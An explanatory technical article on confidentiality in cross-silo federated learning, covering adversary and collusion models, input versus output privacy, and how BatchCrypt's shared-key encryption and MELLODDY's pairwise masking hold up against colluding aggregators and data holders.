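# Cross-silo federated learning: threat models, collusion tolerance and the confidentiality of training data, local gradients and global models

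## What cross-silo federated learning is and whom it must be protected from

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating party, the aggregator. The aggregator combines the changes into an improved model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats over many rounds. In cross-silo federated learning, the owners, or data holders, are a few organisations such as hospitals, banks or drug companies. They want a model that benefits from everyone's data, but confidentiality or the law keeps them from pooling it.

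The method began on phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name for a way of training keyboard and photo software without uploading what people type or photograph. Organisations soon took an interest, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, named the two settings "cross-device" and "cross-silo". Their typical features differ a good deal:

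| | Phones (cross-device) | Organisations (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | up to 10 billion | typically 2 to 100 |
| Availability | a fraction at any time; 5% or more expected to drop out of a round | almost always available |
| Identity | the server cannot address a particular device | every participant has a name |
| Participation | probably once per training task | potentially every round, keeping information in between |

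The number of participants matters most for confidentiality. A phone is one of perhaps several thousand participants in a round, while a hospital may be one of five. The other four may also be its competitors, a possibility that Avent and colleagues raise for organisations in particular. The organisations' steady availability and known identities make protection easier, because they can agree on cryptographic keys once and reuse them every round, whereas a changing set of phones would have to agree on new keys each time.

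The stakes are also higher in the cross-silo setting. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) compares a phone that suggests the wrong next word with a hospital that acts on the wrong diagnosis. Its examples include Owkin, which trains drug-discovery models with pharmaceutical firms on sensitive screening data, and the bank WeBank, which works with the insurer Swiss Re. Because such participants need accurate models and have the computing power, Huang and colleagues expect them to prefer homomorphic encryption to differential privacy. Homomorphic encryption lets the aggregator add numbers while they stay encrypted, whereas differential privacy hides individual contributions by adding noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

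In the more common cross-silo arrangement, and the one considered here, each data holder has the same kind of record about different people. Some projects instead combine different facts about the same people, such as customers shared by a bank and a shop in one town, which requires different training methods.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, from the 2016 paper that introduced the name "federated learning". Suppose $N$ data holders take part, holder $k$ has $n_k$ records, and $n$ is the total number of records. The global model at round $t$ is a long list of numerical weights, $w_t$. In its simplest form, a round has four steps.

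1. The aggregator sends $w_t$ to every data holder. In the first round the weights are random.
2. Each holder works out how the model's average error on its own records, $F_k$, changes with each weight. This gives the local gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$. The holder then moves its copy of the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error: $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
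3. Each holder sends its result, the local update, to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator takes an average in which larger datasets count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Hospital A has 300 records and a gradient of 2, so one step moves its weight to 0.8. Hospital B has 100 records and a gradient of −2, so its weight moves to 1.2. The new global weight is the average weighted by record count, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.9. Averaging the gradients in the same way gives 1, and one step with that gradient also moves the weight from 1.0 to 0.9. McMahan and colleagues show that the two procedures always agree when each holder takes a single step. In that case, sending weights hides nothing that sending gradients would reveal, because anyone who knows the starting weight and the learning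 rate can recover A's gradient from its new weight as (1.0 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 2.

In practice each holder repeats step 2 several times on its own data before sending anything, which distinguishes federated averaging from plain gradient averaging. In the 2016 experiments this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The method works only if all holders start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting weights, the result was bad; when the models shared starting weights, the average performed better than either one. Every data holder therefore needs the current global model at the start of each round, and can read it unless it is sent in encrypted form.

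Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* that each holder can multiply its update by its own weight $n_k/n$ before sending it, which leaves only a plain sum to compute. Most of the cryptography in this field is about computing that sum without showing anyone its terms, a task called secure aggregation.

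### What there is to protect, and from whom

Federated averaging by itself keeps raw records at home and does little else. These are the things a federation might want to keep confidential, with the parties that see them when nobody adds any protection:

| What | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Training data | its own holder |
| Local updates | the aggregator, which also knows who sent each one |
| Global model during training | the aggregator and every data holder, every round |
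| Final global model | the same parties, and anyone to whom they give it |
| A querier's data | whoever runs the model |

A querier is a person or organisation that requests a prediction from the trained model, such as a clinic that submits a patient's heart trace. The clinic may want to hide the trace from the model's owners, who may want to hide the model from the clinic.

The training data tops the list, and the other rows matter largely because they can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues argued, correctly, that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, but it can still reveal a lot. In their own example, a model that works on word counts, the non-zero entries of a user's gradient show exactly which words that user typed. Avent and colleagues concluded that the basic scheme offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and researchers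 have since reconstructed whole training records from what federations share.

The aggregator is the obvious threat because it receives every local update. The other data holders see only the global model, but they can compare it with their own data, and a rival drug company knows what to look for. An industrial federation often releases its model only to the participants who trained it, whereas a model trained on phones may go to hundreds of millions of devices. Avent and colleagues therefore conclude that outsiders are a smaller concern in the cross-silo setting and fellow participants a larger one.

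Systems differ in how much of the table they cover. Ordinary secure aggregation hides the local updates but not the global model. At the other end of the range, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sav, Diaa and colleagues, 2022) presents RHODE, a system built for data such as heart traces and price series. RHODE keeps the gradients and the global model encrypted throughout training and also protects the querier's data.

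### Adversaries, coalitions and the collusion threshold

A claim of confidentiality means little without a specified adversary. Cryptographers model a single adversary who "corrupts" some of the parties and learns everything those parties know.

Parties corrupted by a passive adversary, also called "semi-honest" or "honest-but-curious", follow the protocol but keep everything they receive and try to infer more from it. An active, or malicious, adversary can also make its parties deviate from the protocol, for example by sending a false update to spoil the model or by returning a forged average. When updates are averaged, a single participant that sends arbitrary values can keep the training from converging. Most work on cross-silo systems nevertheless assumes passive parties, on the grounds that the organisations know one another and have signed contracts.

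Threat models also differ in when the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt. Under static corruption, it chooses them before the protocol starts and can't change them later. An adaptive adversary can read some of the traffic before deciding whom to corrupt next, and protection against it is harder to prove.

In the passive, static case, corruption means collusion, in which some parties follow the protocol but share what they know with each other. Sun (2026), in *The Capacity of Interactive Secure Summation*, defines a coalition as a set of colluding parties, its observation as all the messages they receive, and the parties outside the coalition as honest. The coalition's pooled view consists of its members' inputs, keys and random numbers, together with the observation. The messages that members send add nothing to this view, because each follows from what the view already contains.

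The collusion threshold is the size of the largest coalition against which confidentiality still holds. Any stated threshold should also specify whether the coalition may include the aggregator, which matters a great deal. For phones, the threshold can be a fraction. Avent and colleagues, for example, describe an adversary who watches the server and controls up to some share of the devices. Among a million phones, the difference between 500,000 and 500,001 colluders is negligible, but among five hospitals a single extra colluder can determine whether any confidentiality remains.

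### Input privacy and output privacy

Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary service called the ideal functionality. Here, that service is a perfectly trustworthy outsider that receives each data holder's update privately, announces the average and forgets the rest. A real protocol is secure if taking part in it gives an adversary nothing that it wouldn't also have got from the ideal functionality.

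*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) applies this idea to federated learning. Each data holder $i$ of $N$ has a local update $w_i$, and a public function $f$, the average, gives $w^* = f(w_1, \dots, w_N)$. A static, passive adversary may corrupt up to $N-1$ of the data holders and possibly the aggregator too. The protocol must deliver $w^*$ to the data holders, and to the aggregator only if the run requires it. It must also provide input privacy, which means that the adversary learns nothing more about the honest holders' updates than it could infer from the corrupted holders' updates and whatever output it observes.

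To put it in symbols, let $A$ be the set of corrupted data holders and $\mathrm{View}_A$ the coalition's pooled view. The protocol has input privacy if for every permitted $A$ there is an efficient procedure $\mathrm{Sim}$, the simulator, such that

$$\mathrm{View}_A(w_1, \dots, w_N) \;\approx\; \mathrm{Sim}\big(A,\ \{w_i\}_{i \in A},\ w^*\big),$$

where $\approx$ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart. The simulator never receives the honest updates. If it can still produce a convincing imitation of everything the coalition sees, then what the coalition sees can't contain anything about those updates beyond what the simulator already had. When the coalition doesn't receive the average, $w^*$ disappears from the simulator's list. An aggregator acting alone, in a run whose result it doesn't get, must therefore learn nothing about the values of the updates.

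Information theorists use a stricter version that holds even against unlimited computing power. Zhao and Sun (2022), in *Secure Summation*, write $X_k$ for the message that holder $k$ sends to the server and $Z_k$ for its key. For every set $\mathcal{T}$ of data holders who might collude with the server, they require

$$I\Big(w_1,\dots,w_N;\ X_1,\dots,X_N \,\Big|\, \textstyle\sum_k w_k,\ \{w_k, Z_k\}_{k\in\mathcal{T}}\Big) = 0 .$$

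$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one set of values reveals about another. The terms after the bar are what the coalition may know anyway: the sum, and its own members' inputs and keys. Given those, the messages must reveal exactly nothing more. This perfect secrecy needs keys as long as the data they hide. Protocols that stretch a short random seed into a long mask can't provide it, as Zhang and colleagues note, so they rely on computational secrecy, which is weaker.

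Both versions depart from an older notion, aggregator obliviousness, which comes from research on wireless sensor networks and was later applied to smart electricity meters. Under this notion, the server should learn only the sum, and the sensors, even if they all collude, should learn neither the sum nor anything about an honest sensor's reading. Sensors that collude with the server should learn only what follows from the sum and their own readings. This suits electricity meters, which have no use for the neighbourhood's total consumption, but it suits federated learning badly, because data holders join to receive the combined model, while the server only coordinates and doesn't need it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that letting the server read the average in every round only adds to the leakage, and that definitions that allow this have excluded designs in which only the data holders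 can decrypt. They accept that the server may have a claim to the finished model, and their definition makes its access to that model a choice for each run.

Input privacy concerns only how a function is computed, which Avent and colleagues separate from the question of what the function is. If the average itself reveals that a certain patient was in the training data, a protocol with perfect input privacy will still deliver that average to everyone entitled to it. Output privacy means that the result reveals little about any one record or data holder, and it needs other tools, chiefly differential privacy. Most cryptographic papers on aggregation, including that of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, set output privacy aside as a separate problem. That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but a hospital deciding whether to join needs both kinds of privacy.

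### What subtraction does to the threshold

Suppose five hospitals hold the updates 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with equal weights. A perfect protocol gives them all the average, 6. Since there are five of them, they all know that the updates add up to 30.

Now suppose the hospitals with updates 2, 4, 6 and 8 share them with each other. Their updates add up to 20, and subtracting that from the total of 30 gives them the fifth hospital's exact update, 10. They can do this without breaking any encryption or getting help from the aggregator.

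If only the hospitals with 2, 4 and 6 collude, they can subtract their own 12 from the total and learn that the other two updates add up to 18. The pair could be 8 and 10 or 3 and 15, and the protocol's messages don't indicate which. But if everyone knows that updates lie between 0 and 10, a sum of 18 means that both are at least 8. Input privacy permits that inference because it follows from the average and the coalition's own data, while whether it does any harm is a question of output privacy.

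Real updates are lists of many numbers, and the coalition simply repeats the subtraction for each one. Unequal datasets don't prevent it either. With known dataset sizes the last honest update is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\Big(n\,w^* - \sum_{i \neq k} n_i w_i\Big).$$

Small rounding errors in the published average give little protection. If weights are equal and the average is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the recovered update is off by at most $N\varepsilon$. In a federation of two, each member can recover the other's update without collusion by subtracting its own from the sum. Cross-silo federations usually range from two participants upward, so this case matters when deciding whether to use encryption.

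Theorems on secure summation include this limit. Zhao and Sun let the server collude with at most $N-2$ data holders, because with $N-1$ "there is nothing to hide". Zhang and colleagues study a network without a server, in which every participant receives the sum, and put the maximum at $N-3$. Their number is lower because it counts only the *other* participants with whom a curious participant may collude, though they present it as a difference between the two settings. With five hospitals, the server may collude with three hospitals in the first model, and a curious hospital may collude with two others in the second. In both cases, the coalition has three hospitals' updates and two hospitals remain outside it. The safest way to state the limit is that at least two data holders must stay honest.

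Raising the collusion threshold to $N-2$ can require more communication and randomness, depending on where the keys come from. Zhao and Sun prove that if a trusted party hands out suitable keys in advance, the minimum communication and key sizes are the same for every threshold up to $N-2$. For each symbol of the sum, each holder sends one symbol and holds one symbol of key, and all the keys together contain $N-1$ independent symbols. A federation with such a dealer therefore has no reason to choose a lower threshold. Sun removes the dealer and lets the parties generate their own randomness and exchange messages over several rounds, with one of them receiving the sum. To withstand coalitions of $T$ parties, they must then exchange at least $N(N-1)/(N-T)$ symbols and generate at least $T(N-1)/(N-T)$ random symbols per symbol of the sum. For five parties, raising $T$ from 1 to 3 doubles the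 communication from 5 symbols to 10 and increases the randomness from 1 symbol to 6.

Many papers nonetheless claim a threshold of $N-1$. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove input privacy against the aggregator together with up to $N-1$ data holders, and they acknowledge that when only one holder is honest, the adversary inevitably learns its contribution from the average. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't protect the last honest update. The simulator receives the average and the other $N-1$ updates, so it can compute the last one by subtraction, and the privacy definition therefore permits this leak. The proof is still useful because it also covers every smaller coalition, and its guarantee is meaningful when at most $N-2$ data holders collude. Once the exact average is revealed, $N-2$ is the largest threshold that protects anyone's update.

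Tolerating $N-1$ colluding parties is meaningful only if the coalition doesn't see the average. Otherwise, it can use the average and its own inputs to compute the remaining one. Aggregator obliviousness covers such a case, because sensors that never receive the sum have nothing to subtract their inputs from, however many of them collude. Sun finds the same for summation with a single recipient. A coalition of $N-1$ that includes the recipient can compute every input, but the $N-1$ parties other than the recipient must learn nothing about the recipient's input, and his schemes meet that requirement.

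Data holders in federated learning do need the model's benefits, so keeping the average from them takes more work. RHODE does this by never decrypting the model during training, which makes Sav and colleagues' claim that it withstands $N-1$ colluding data holders meaningful. If four of the five hospitals colluded, they would have their own values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and an encrypted average that they couldn't decrypt, because decryption requires a key share from every data holder. If the fifth hospital contributed its share and the average was 6, the other four could work out that its value was 10.

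## BatchCrypt: one decryption key shared by all data holders

The simplest way to hide local updates from the aggregator is to give every data holder the same decryption key and withhold it from the aggregator. The data holders encrypt their updates, the aggregator adds them up without being able to read them, and each data holder decrypts the total. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, applied such encryption to neural networks and called the overhead tolerable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *BatchCrypt*, measured the overhead in FATE, WeBank's open-source software for federated learning between organisations. The team, from two universities and WeBank, found that encryption and decryption took up more than 80% of each training round, and designed BatchCrypt to reduce that share.

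Before training starts, the aggregator picks one data holder at random as the leader. The leader generates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting, then sends both keys and the model's starting weights to the other data holders.

1. Each data holder computes its local gradient and encrypts it with the public key.
2. It sends the ciphertext to the aggregator over a private channel, an ordinary secure internet connection that nobody else can read.
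3. The aggregator waits for all the ciphertexts, adds them and sends the encrypted total to everyone.
4. Each data holder decrypts the total and updates its own copy of the model.

The aggregator never sees the global model, even after training ends. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a cloud company running the aggregator has no claim to the model, and the secure aggregation then used for phones revealed the summed updates to the server. The data holders see the summed gradient and the global model in every round.

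### Adding numbers without reading them

FATE used the Paillier cryptosystem, in which the public key is a large number $n$, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a whole number $m$ smaller than $n$, a data holder picks a fresh random number $r$ and computes

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m) = (1+n)^m\, r^n \bmod n^2 .$$

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of $1+n$, so the product is an encryption of the sum:

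$$\mathrm{Enc}(m_1)\cdot \mathrm{Enc}(m_2) \bmod n^2 = (1+n)^{m_1+m_2}\,(r_1 r_2)^n \bmod n^2 .$$

In a toy example with the key $n = 15$, a hospital with the update 2 picks $r = 2$ at random and sends 158. Another with the update 4 picks $r = 4$ and sends 214. The aggregator multiplies the two ciphertexts, divides by $n^2 = 225$ and keeps the remainder, 62. Anyone who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 can decrypt 62 and get 6, the sum of the updates. With $r = 7$ the first hospital would have sent 58 instead of 158, so the aggregator can't discover an update by encrypting guesses and comparing the results.

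Real keys need at least 2,048 bits to be secure, which makes multiplication slow and ciphertexts long. A ciphertext is a remainder modulo $n^2$, so with a 2,048-bit key it takes up to 4,096 bits, 128 times as many as a typical 32-bit gradient value. (Zhang and colleagues give 64 times, because they treat a ciphertext as the same length as the key.) On a 16-core machine, encrypting 900,000 values one at a time took 19 minutes and decrypting them took 6. Computing the gradients took less than 0.5% of the time in a round, so faster graphics processors would have saved almost no time.

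### Packing a hundred values into one ciphertext

A single gradient value leaves most of a Paillier plaintext empty. BatchCrypt fills the space by writing many values side by side and encrypting them as one long number. In decimal digits, a hospital with the values 12 and 34 would write 012034, with a zero before each value to leave room for carrying. A hospital with 25 and 50 would write 025050. The two numbers add up to 037084, which splits into the correct sums, 37 and 84.

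Gradients are positive and negative fractions with no fixed limit, so they need preparation before they fit this scheme. BatchCrypt first clips them to a range from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Too large an $\alpha$ makes rounding coarse, while too small an $\alpha$ removes most of the information in the largest gradients. Each data holder sends the aggregator the range and number of its gradients in every layer of the model. The aggregator uses these to fit a bell curve and choose the $\alpha$ that gives the smallest combined error from clipping and rounding.

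The data holders then round the clipped values to 16-bit whole numbers on a symmetric scale, so that opposite gradients cancel. On an asymmetric scale, −1 might become −128 and 1 become 127, which add up to −1 instead of 0. The data holders write negative numbers in two's complement, the notation processors use to add signed numbers, with two sign bits that show whether a sum has overflowed and in which direction. The scale also allows for the number of data holders, so that the total fits in the available bits.

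Zhang and colleagues tested the system with nine data holders in Amazon datacentres in Tokyo, Hong Kong, London, Virginia and Oregon, with the aggregator in Oregon. They trained a small classifier of clothing images, a larger classifier of everyday objects and a text generator. These are the average time and total traffic per round:

| Model | Weights | No encryption | One value per ciphertext | BatchCrypt |
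|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 102,000 | 5.5 s, 7 MB | 212 s, 1.1 GB | 9.1 s, 17 MB |
| Everyday objects | 1.25 million | 9.8 s, 86 MB | 2,726 s, 13.1 GB | 38.5 s, 190 MB |
| Text | 4.02 million | 12.8 s, 276 MB | 8,778 s, 44.1 GB | 94.6 s, 450 MB |

BatchCrypt was thus 23, 71 and 93 times as fast as the existing software and cut traffic by factors of 66, 71 and 101. Training was still slower than without encryption, taking seven times as long for the text model. Encrypting values one at a time had slowed that model's training almost 700-fold according to the times in the table, although the paper gives a figure of 154 elsewhere.

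The rounding had little effect on model quality. Accuracy went from 88.62% to 88.37% on clothing and from 73.97% to 74.04% on objects, and the text model's error fell slightly. Eight-bit values were too coarse and lowered the object classifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. These figures come from simulated training. Zhang and colleagues combined them with the measured round times and projected that the text model would take 105 hours to train instead of 8,484 hours (nearly a year).

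### Who can read what

Zhang and colleagues assume a passive aggregator and conclude that "no information can be learned by the server or an external party". This is true of the ciphertexts, because the aggregator has no private key and learns only how long the updates are. But the clipping step reveals slightly more. Since the aggregator can't decrypt anything, data holders must send it their gradient ranges for each layer in readable form in every round. These ranges reveal very little compared with millions of gradient values, but still more than input privacy allows an aggregator to learn when it doesn't receive the result.

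When data holders collude without the aggregator, they all have the private key, but their private channels to the aggregator keep them from seeing anyone else's ciphertext, so the total is the only useful thing they can decrypt. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues conclude that up to $N-1$ colluding data holders learn no more than what the total and their own updates imply. If $N-1$ collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total to recover the remaining one. BatchCrypt protects against such coalitions as well as any design that reveals the exact sum.

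It fails when the aggregator joins forces with a single data holder. The aggregator has all the ciphertexts $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the data holder has the private key $sk$, and together they can compute

$$w_i = \mathrm{Dec}(sk, c_i) \quad \text{for every } i .$$

Suppose five hospitals have updates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the aggregator colludes with the first. In a scheme with input privacy, the pair would learn only the sum of the other four updates, 28. With BatchCrypt's shared key, they can read 4, 6, 8 and 10 separately and know which hospital sent each one. The collusion threshold is therefore $N-2$ data holders if the aggregator stays out of the coalition, and zero if it takes part.

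Adding more data holders makes this worse, because any of them can leak the key. If each had an independent 1% chance of passing the key to the aggregator, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five data holders and 63% with a hundred. The key also stays the same throughout training, so an aggregator that has kept the old ciphertexts can decrypt the updates from every past round once it gets the key. A thief who steals the key from one data holder and the ciphertexts from the aggregator can do the same without any data holder's consent. If a data holder runs the aggregator, it can read everyone's updates from the first round onward without colluding with anyone.

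### The same key in hybrid encryption

Designs from 2025 and 2026 still depend on the aggregator and the data holders not colluding. *Federated Learning* (Correia, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to spare small devices the work of homomorphic encryption. It combines PASTA, a fast symmetric cipher, with BFV, a homomorphic scheme. A trusted authority gives each data holder $i$ its own PASTA key $k_i$ and gives all of them the same BFV private key. Each data holder encrypts its update with PASTA and encrypts $k_i$ with BFV. The aggregator then uses the encrypted key to run PASTA's decryption under BFV. This lets it convert the update into a BFV ciphertext and add it to the others without seeing the update or $k_i$.

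The method reduces the size of the data holders' uploads but gives the aggregator more computation. In a test on handwritten digits with 12 data holders, of whom four trained in each round, uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone. Accuracy was 97.6%, against 98.9% without encryption. The aggregator needed 1,451 seconds to convert one data holder's update, for a model of only 8,000 weights.

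Correia and colleagues assume that the setup is trustworthy, that all data holders are honest, and that the aggregator is curious but colludes with none of them. Under these assumptions, the system hides the updates and the global model from the aggregator and from outsiders. They acknowledge that one dishonest data holder could break the system. A data holder that intercepts another's message can use the shared BFV key to recover $k_i$, then use $k_i$ to decrypt the update. *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with the same weakness, in which a trusted dealer hands out the keys.

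Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, set out to remove it. They assume that data holders compute their updates correctly but may intercept each other's traffic, and they offer two defences. In the first, the data holder adds a secret random mask $M_i$ to its PASTA key and sends $\mathrm{Enc}(k_i + M_i)$. The aggregator knows the mask and subtracts it under encryption:

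$$\mathrm{Enc}(k_i + M_i) - M_i = \mathrm{Enc}(k_i).$$

An eavesdropping data holder can decrypt only $k_i + M_i$, which is useless without the mask $M_i$. In the second defence, each data holder encrypts $\mathrm{Enc}(k_i)$ again with RSA, a standard public-key method, so that only the aggregator can remove the outer layer. Masking takes the aggregator about a millisecond per data holder, and RSA takes 12 to 19 seconds, both negligible compared with the time the conversion takes. Neither defence had much effect on accuracy.

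Both defences stop the eavesdropper, but the aggregator still receives $\mathrm{Enc}(k_i)$. If it passes this to any data holder along with the PASTA ciphertext, that data holder can decrypt the update just as before. Costa and colleagues keep the assumption that the aggregator and the data holders don't collude, and leave designs with more than one homomorphic key to future work. Their defences keep the PASTA key from the other data holders on its way to the aggregator, as BatchCrypt's secure connections already did for the whole message in 2020.

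### Why designers accept the risk

In 2020 the realistic alternative to a shared key was often no encryption. Zhang and colleagues' contacts at WeBank told them that the overhead of encrypting gradients was too high for most of the bank's federated applications, which were therefore limited to cases such as "trustworthy partners" or departments of one company. For these applications, a shared key was an improvement because it hid the updates from the aggregator, even though it did not protect against collusion.

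It was also easy to add to existing software. Data holders encrypt just before sending and decrypt just after receiving, and the training method stays the same. General-purpose secure computation would have required redesigning the training algorithm, and secure aggregation for phones required participants to coordinate new masks in every round. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, who propose a protocol with separate keys, agree that a single key is the simplest and most efficient choice where private channels exist and nobody colludes with the aggregator.

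Commercial products distribute the keys in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes a version of the company's medical-imaging software in which the server has no key and each hospital decrypts the combined model itself, so each must hold the whole key. In a test where all the participants ran on one machine and network delays had little effect, encryption lengthened training by 16% to 20% and made messages 15 times larger. IBM's product documentation page *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* likewise describes giving the private key to the participants but not to the aggregator.

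Overhead has become a weaker argument for sharing a key since 2020. *FLASHE* (2021), another encryption module for FATE, added at most 6% to unencrypted training time and did not increase traffic. Few federations now have to choose between a shared key and no encryption, so the case for sharing the key depends more on trust between the partners.

Hospitals have reasons beyond acquaintance and contracts to follow the protocol. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues cite legal safeguards and shared interests. Huang and colleagues add that attackers are less likely to take over an organisation than a phone, though their argument concerns attackers who sabotage the model. These are good reasons to expect that a hospital won't misuse its key, but weaker reasons to expect that none of five or ten hospitals will ever lose it. The other hospitals would have no way of noticing, because copying a key and some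 stored ciphertexts changes nothing in the training.

*SenseCrypt* (2025) gives the key to a separate key-management service instead of the data holders, and the service decrypts only the combined model. A dishonest data holder then cannot decrypt anything, but the service and the aggregator together can still read every update. Splitting the key among the data holders, so that nobody can decrypt alone, avoids both problems.

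## MELLODDY: ten drug companies adding masks to their updates

A federation can also do without a decryption key. In pairwise masking, each pair of data holders agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The aggregator receives numbers that look random, but the masks cancel when it adds the updates together. Ten competing drug companies protected their updates this way in MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with money from the European Union and the drug industry.

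*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. Its models predicted how molecules would perform in laboratory tests, called assays. An assay might test whether a molecule acts on a certain protein or is toxic. The companies trained the models on about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays, covering about 20 million compounds. They added about 2 billion measurements from quicker, rougher screening tests.

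All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, though the gains were modest. Oldenhof and colleagues measured each gain as a share of the distance between a company's own model and a perfect one. The typical gain was 4% for judging whether a molecule is active and 2% for estimating how active it is. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from 2026, the companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at judging whether a molecule is active, where 1 is perfect. A model at 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71. The range of molecules the models could predict with confidence grew by about 10%. Computing for the third and last yearly run cost $1.19 million.

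### What the companies wanted to hide

Most of the data described molecules that were not yet patented. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (Simm, Humbeck and colleagues, 2021) lists what the companies considered sensitive, including the structures of their molecules, the test results, and which of their molecules resembled a rival's. Keeping these similarities secret ruled out some standard ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, because those methods compare molecules across companies. The companies also kept their assays and target proteins secret, so they couldn't agree on a common list of things to predict.

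The design of the neural network got around this. All ten companies jointly trained its first layers, the trunk, which took in a molecule's fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones recording which chemical fragments the molecule contains. Each company had its own final layers, the head, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's assays and stayed in the company's own part of the platform. The global model was therefore only the trunk, but it could still be large. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), the project's study of inference attacks, gives an example with 192 million weights.

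Gradients for the trunk can reveal which molecules a company trained on. In a membership test, an attacker picks a molecule and checks whether it was in the training data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that such tests were more than 90% accurate on a single company's update. A rival could use them to learn which drugs the company was working on, and the project gave this risk its highest severity rating.

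### How the masks cancel

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have the updates 2, 4 and 6. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 120 becomes 20 and −1 becomes 99. A and B agree on the random mask 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 58. In each pair, the company that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Company | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 37 + 81 | 20 |
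| B | 4 | − 37 + 58 | 25 |
| C | 6 | − 81 − 58 | 67 |

The server adds 20, 25 and 67 to get 112, which wraps around to 12, the sum of the three updates. In general, company $i$ with update $w_i$ sends

$$y_i = w_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji} \pmod R,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the mask that companies $i$ and $j$ share and $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the $y_i$ add up to the sum of the $w_i$. As in BatchCrypt, the companies first scale and round their updates to whole numbers. They also need a new mask for every value in every round, since a server that received two messages with the same mask could subtract one from the other and see how the update had changed.

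If the server colludes with A, it learns the masks 37 and 81. It can remove 37 from B's message, which leaves 62, but B's update is still hidden behind the mask that B and C share. The 62 could be an update of 4 with a mask of 58, or an update of 9 with a mask of 53. Removing 81 from C's message leaves 48. Adding 62 and 48 gives 110, which wraps around to 10, the sum of B's and C's updates. A could have worked out this sum without the server by subtracting its own 2 from the total of 12.

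### Hiding the total from the server

With pairwise masks alone, the server learns the total in every round and can follow the trunk as it develops. To prevent this, the companies added one more mask, which all of them knew and the server did not. Suppose this common mask is 45 in the example. The three companies now send 65, 70 and 12, which add up to 47 after wrapping around. The server returns 47, and the companies subtract 45 three times, wrapping around again, to get 12.

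Like BatchCrypt's shared key, the common mask hides the model from the server, but leaking it does less damage. If a company reveals the common mask, the server can recover the total, while the pairwise masks still hide the individual updates.

Each mask is simple to compute, but the method needs many of them. With ten companies, each value needs nine pairwise masks and the common one, so a trunk with 192 million weights would require each company to generate nearly 2 billion random numbers per round. To reduce this number, the companies used a shared random seed to choose the same subset of positions, sent only the values at those positions and left the other weights unchanged in that round. They couldn't simply leave out the many gradient values that were zero, because the masks hide which values are zero at the other companies.

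### What coalitions of the ten companies could learn

Oldenhof and colleagues state that the server, acting alone, learns nothing about the updates or their total. A company acting alone, they say, learns the total and may detect that someone trained on a certain molecule, but can't tell who. Pejo and colleagues note that the server can still see how many weights the trunk has.

The project's description of the platform gives no collusion threshold. It is possible to derive one from the masks, with the help of a result by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. They found that with truly random pairwise masks, privacy holds for the remaining participants even if the server can read the memory of some of them. For ten companies and a passive server, this gives the following picture:

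| Coalition | What it learns about the others' updates | Where the statement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Server alone | nothing | the project |
| Server and one company | the sum of the other nine | derived from the masks |
| Server and eight companies | the sum of the other two | derived from the masks |
| Nine companies, with or without the server | the tenth company's exact update | derived from the masks |

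If the server colludes with one company, each of the other nine still has eight masks that the colluders don't know. If it colludes with eight, the remaining two share only one mask that the colluders don't know, but that is enough to hide their individual updates. Nine colluding companies don't need the masks, because they can find the tenth company's update by subtracting their own from the total.

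MELLODDY therefore tolerates collusion among up to eight of the ten companies, with or without the server. The server's help gains them nothing, because they already know the total and their own updates. With BatchCrypt, by contrast, the server and a single data holder could together read every update.

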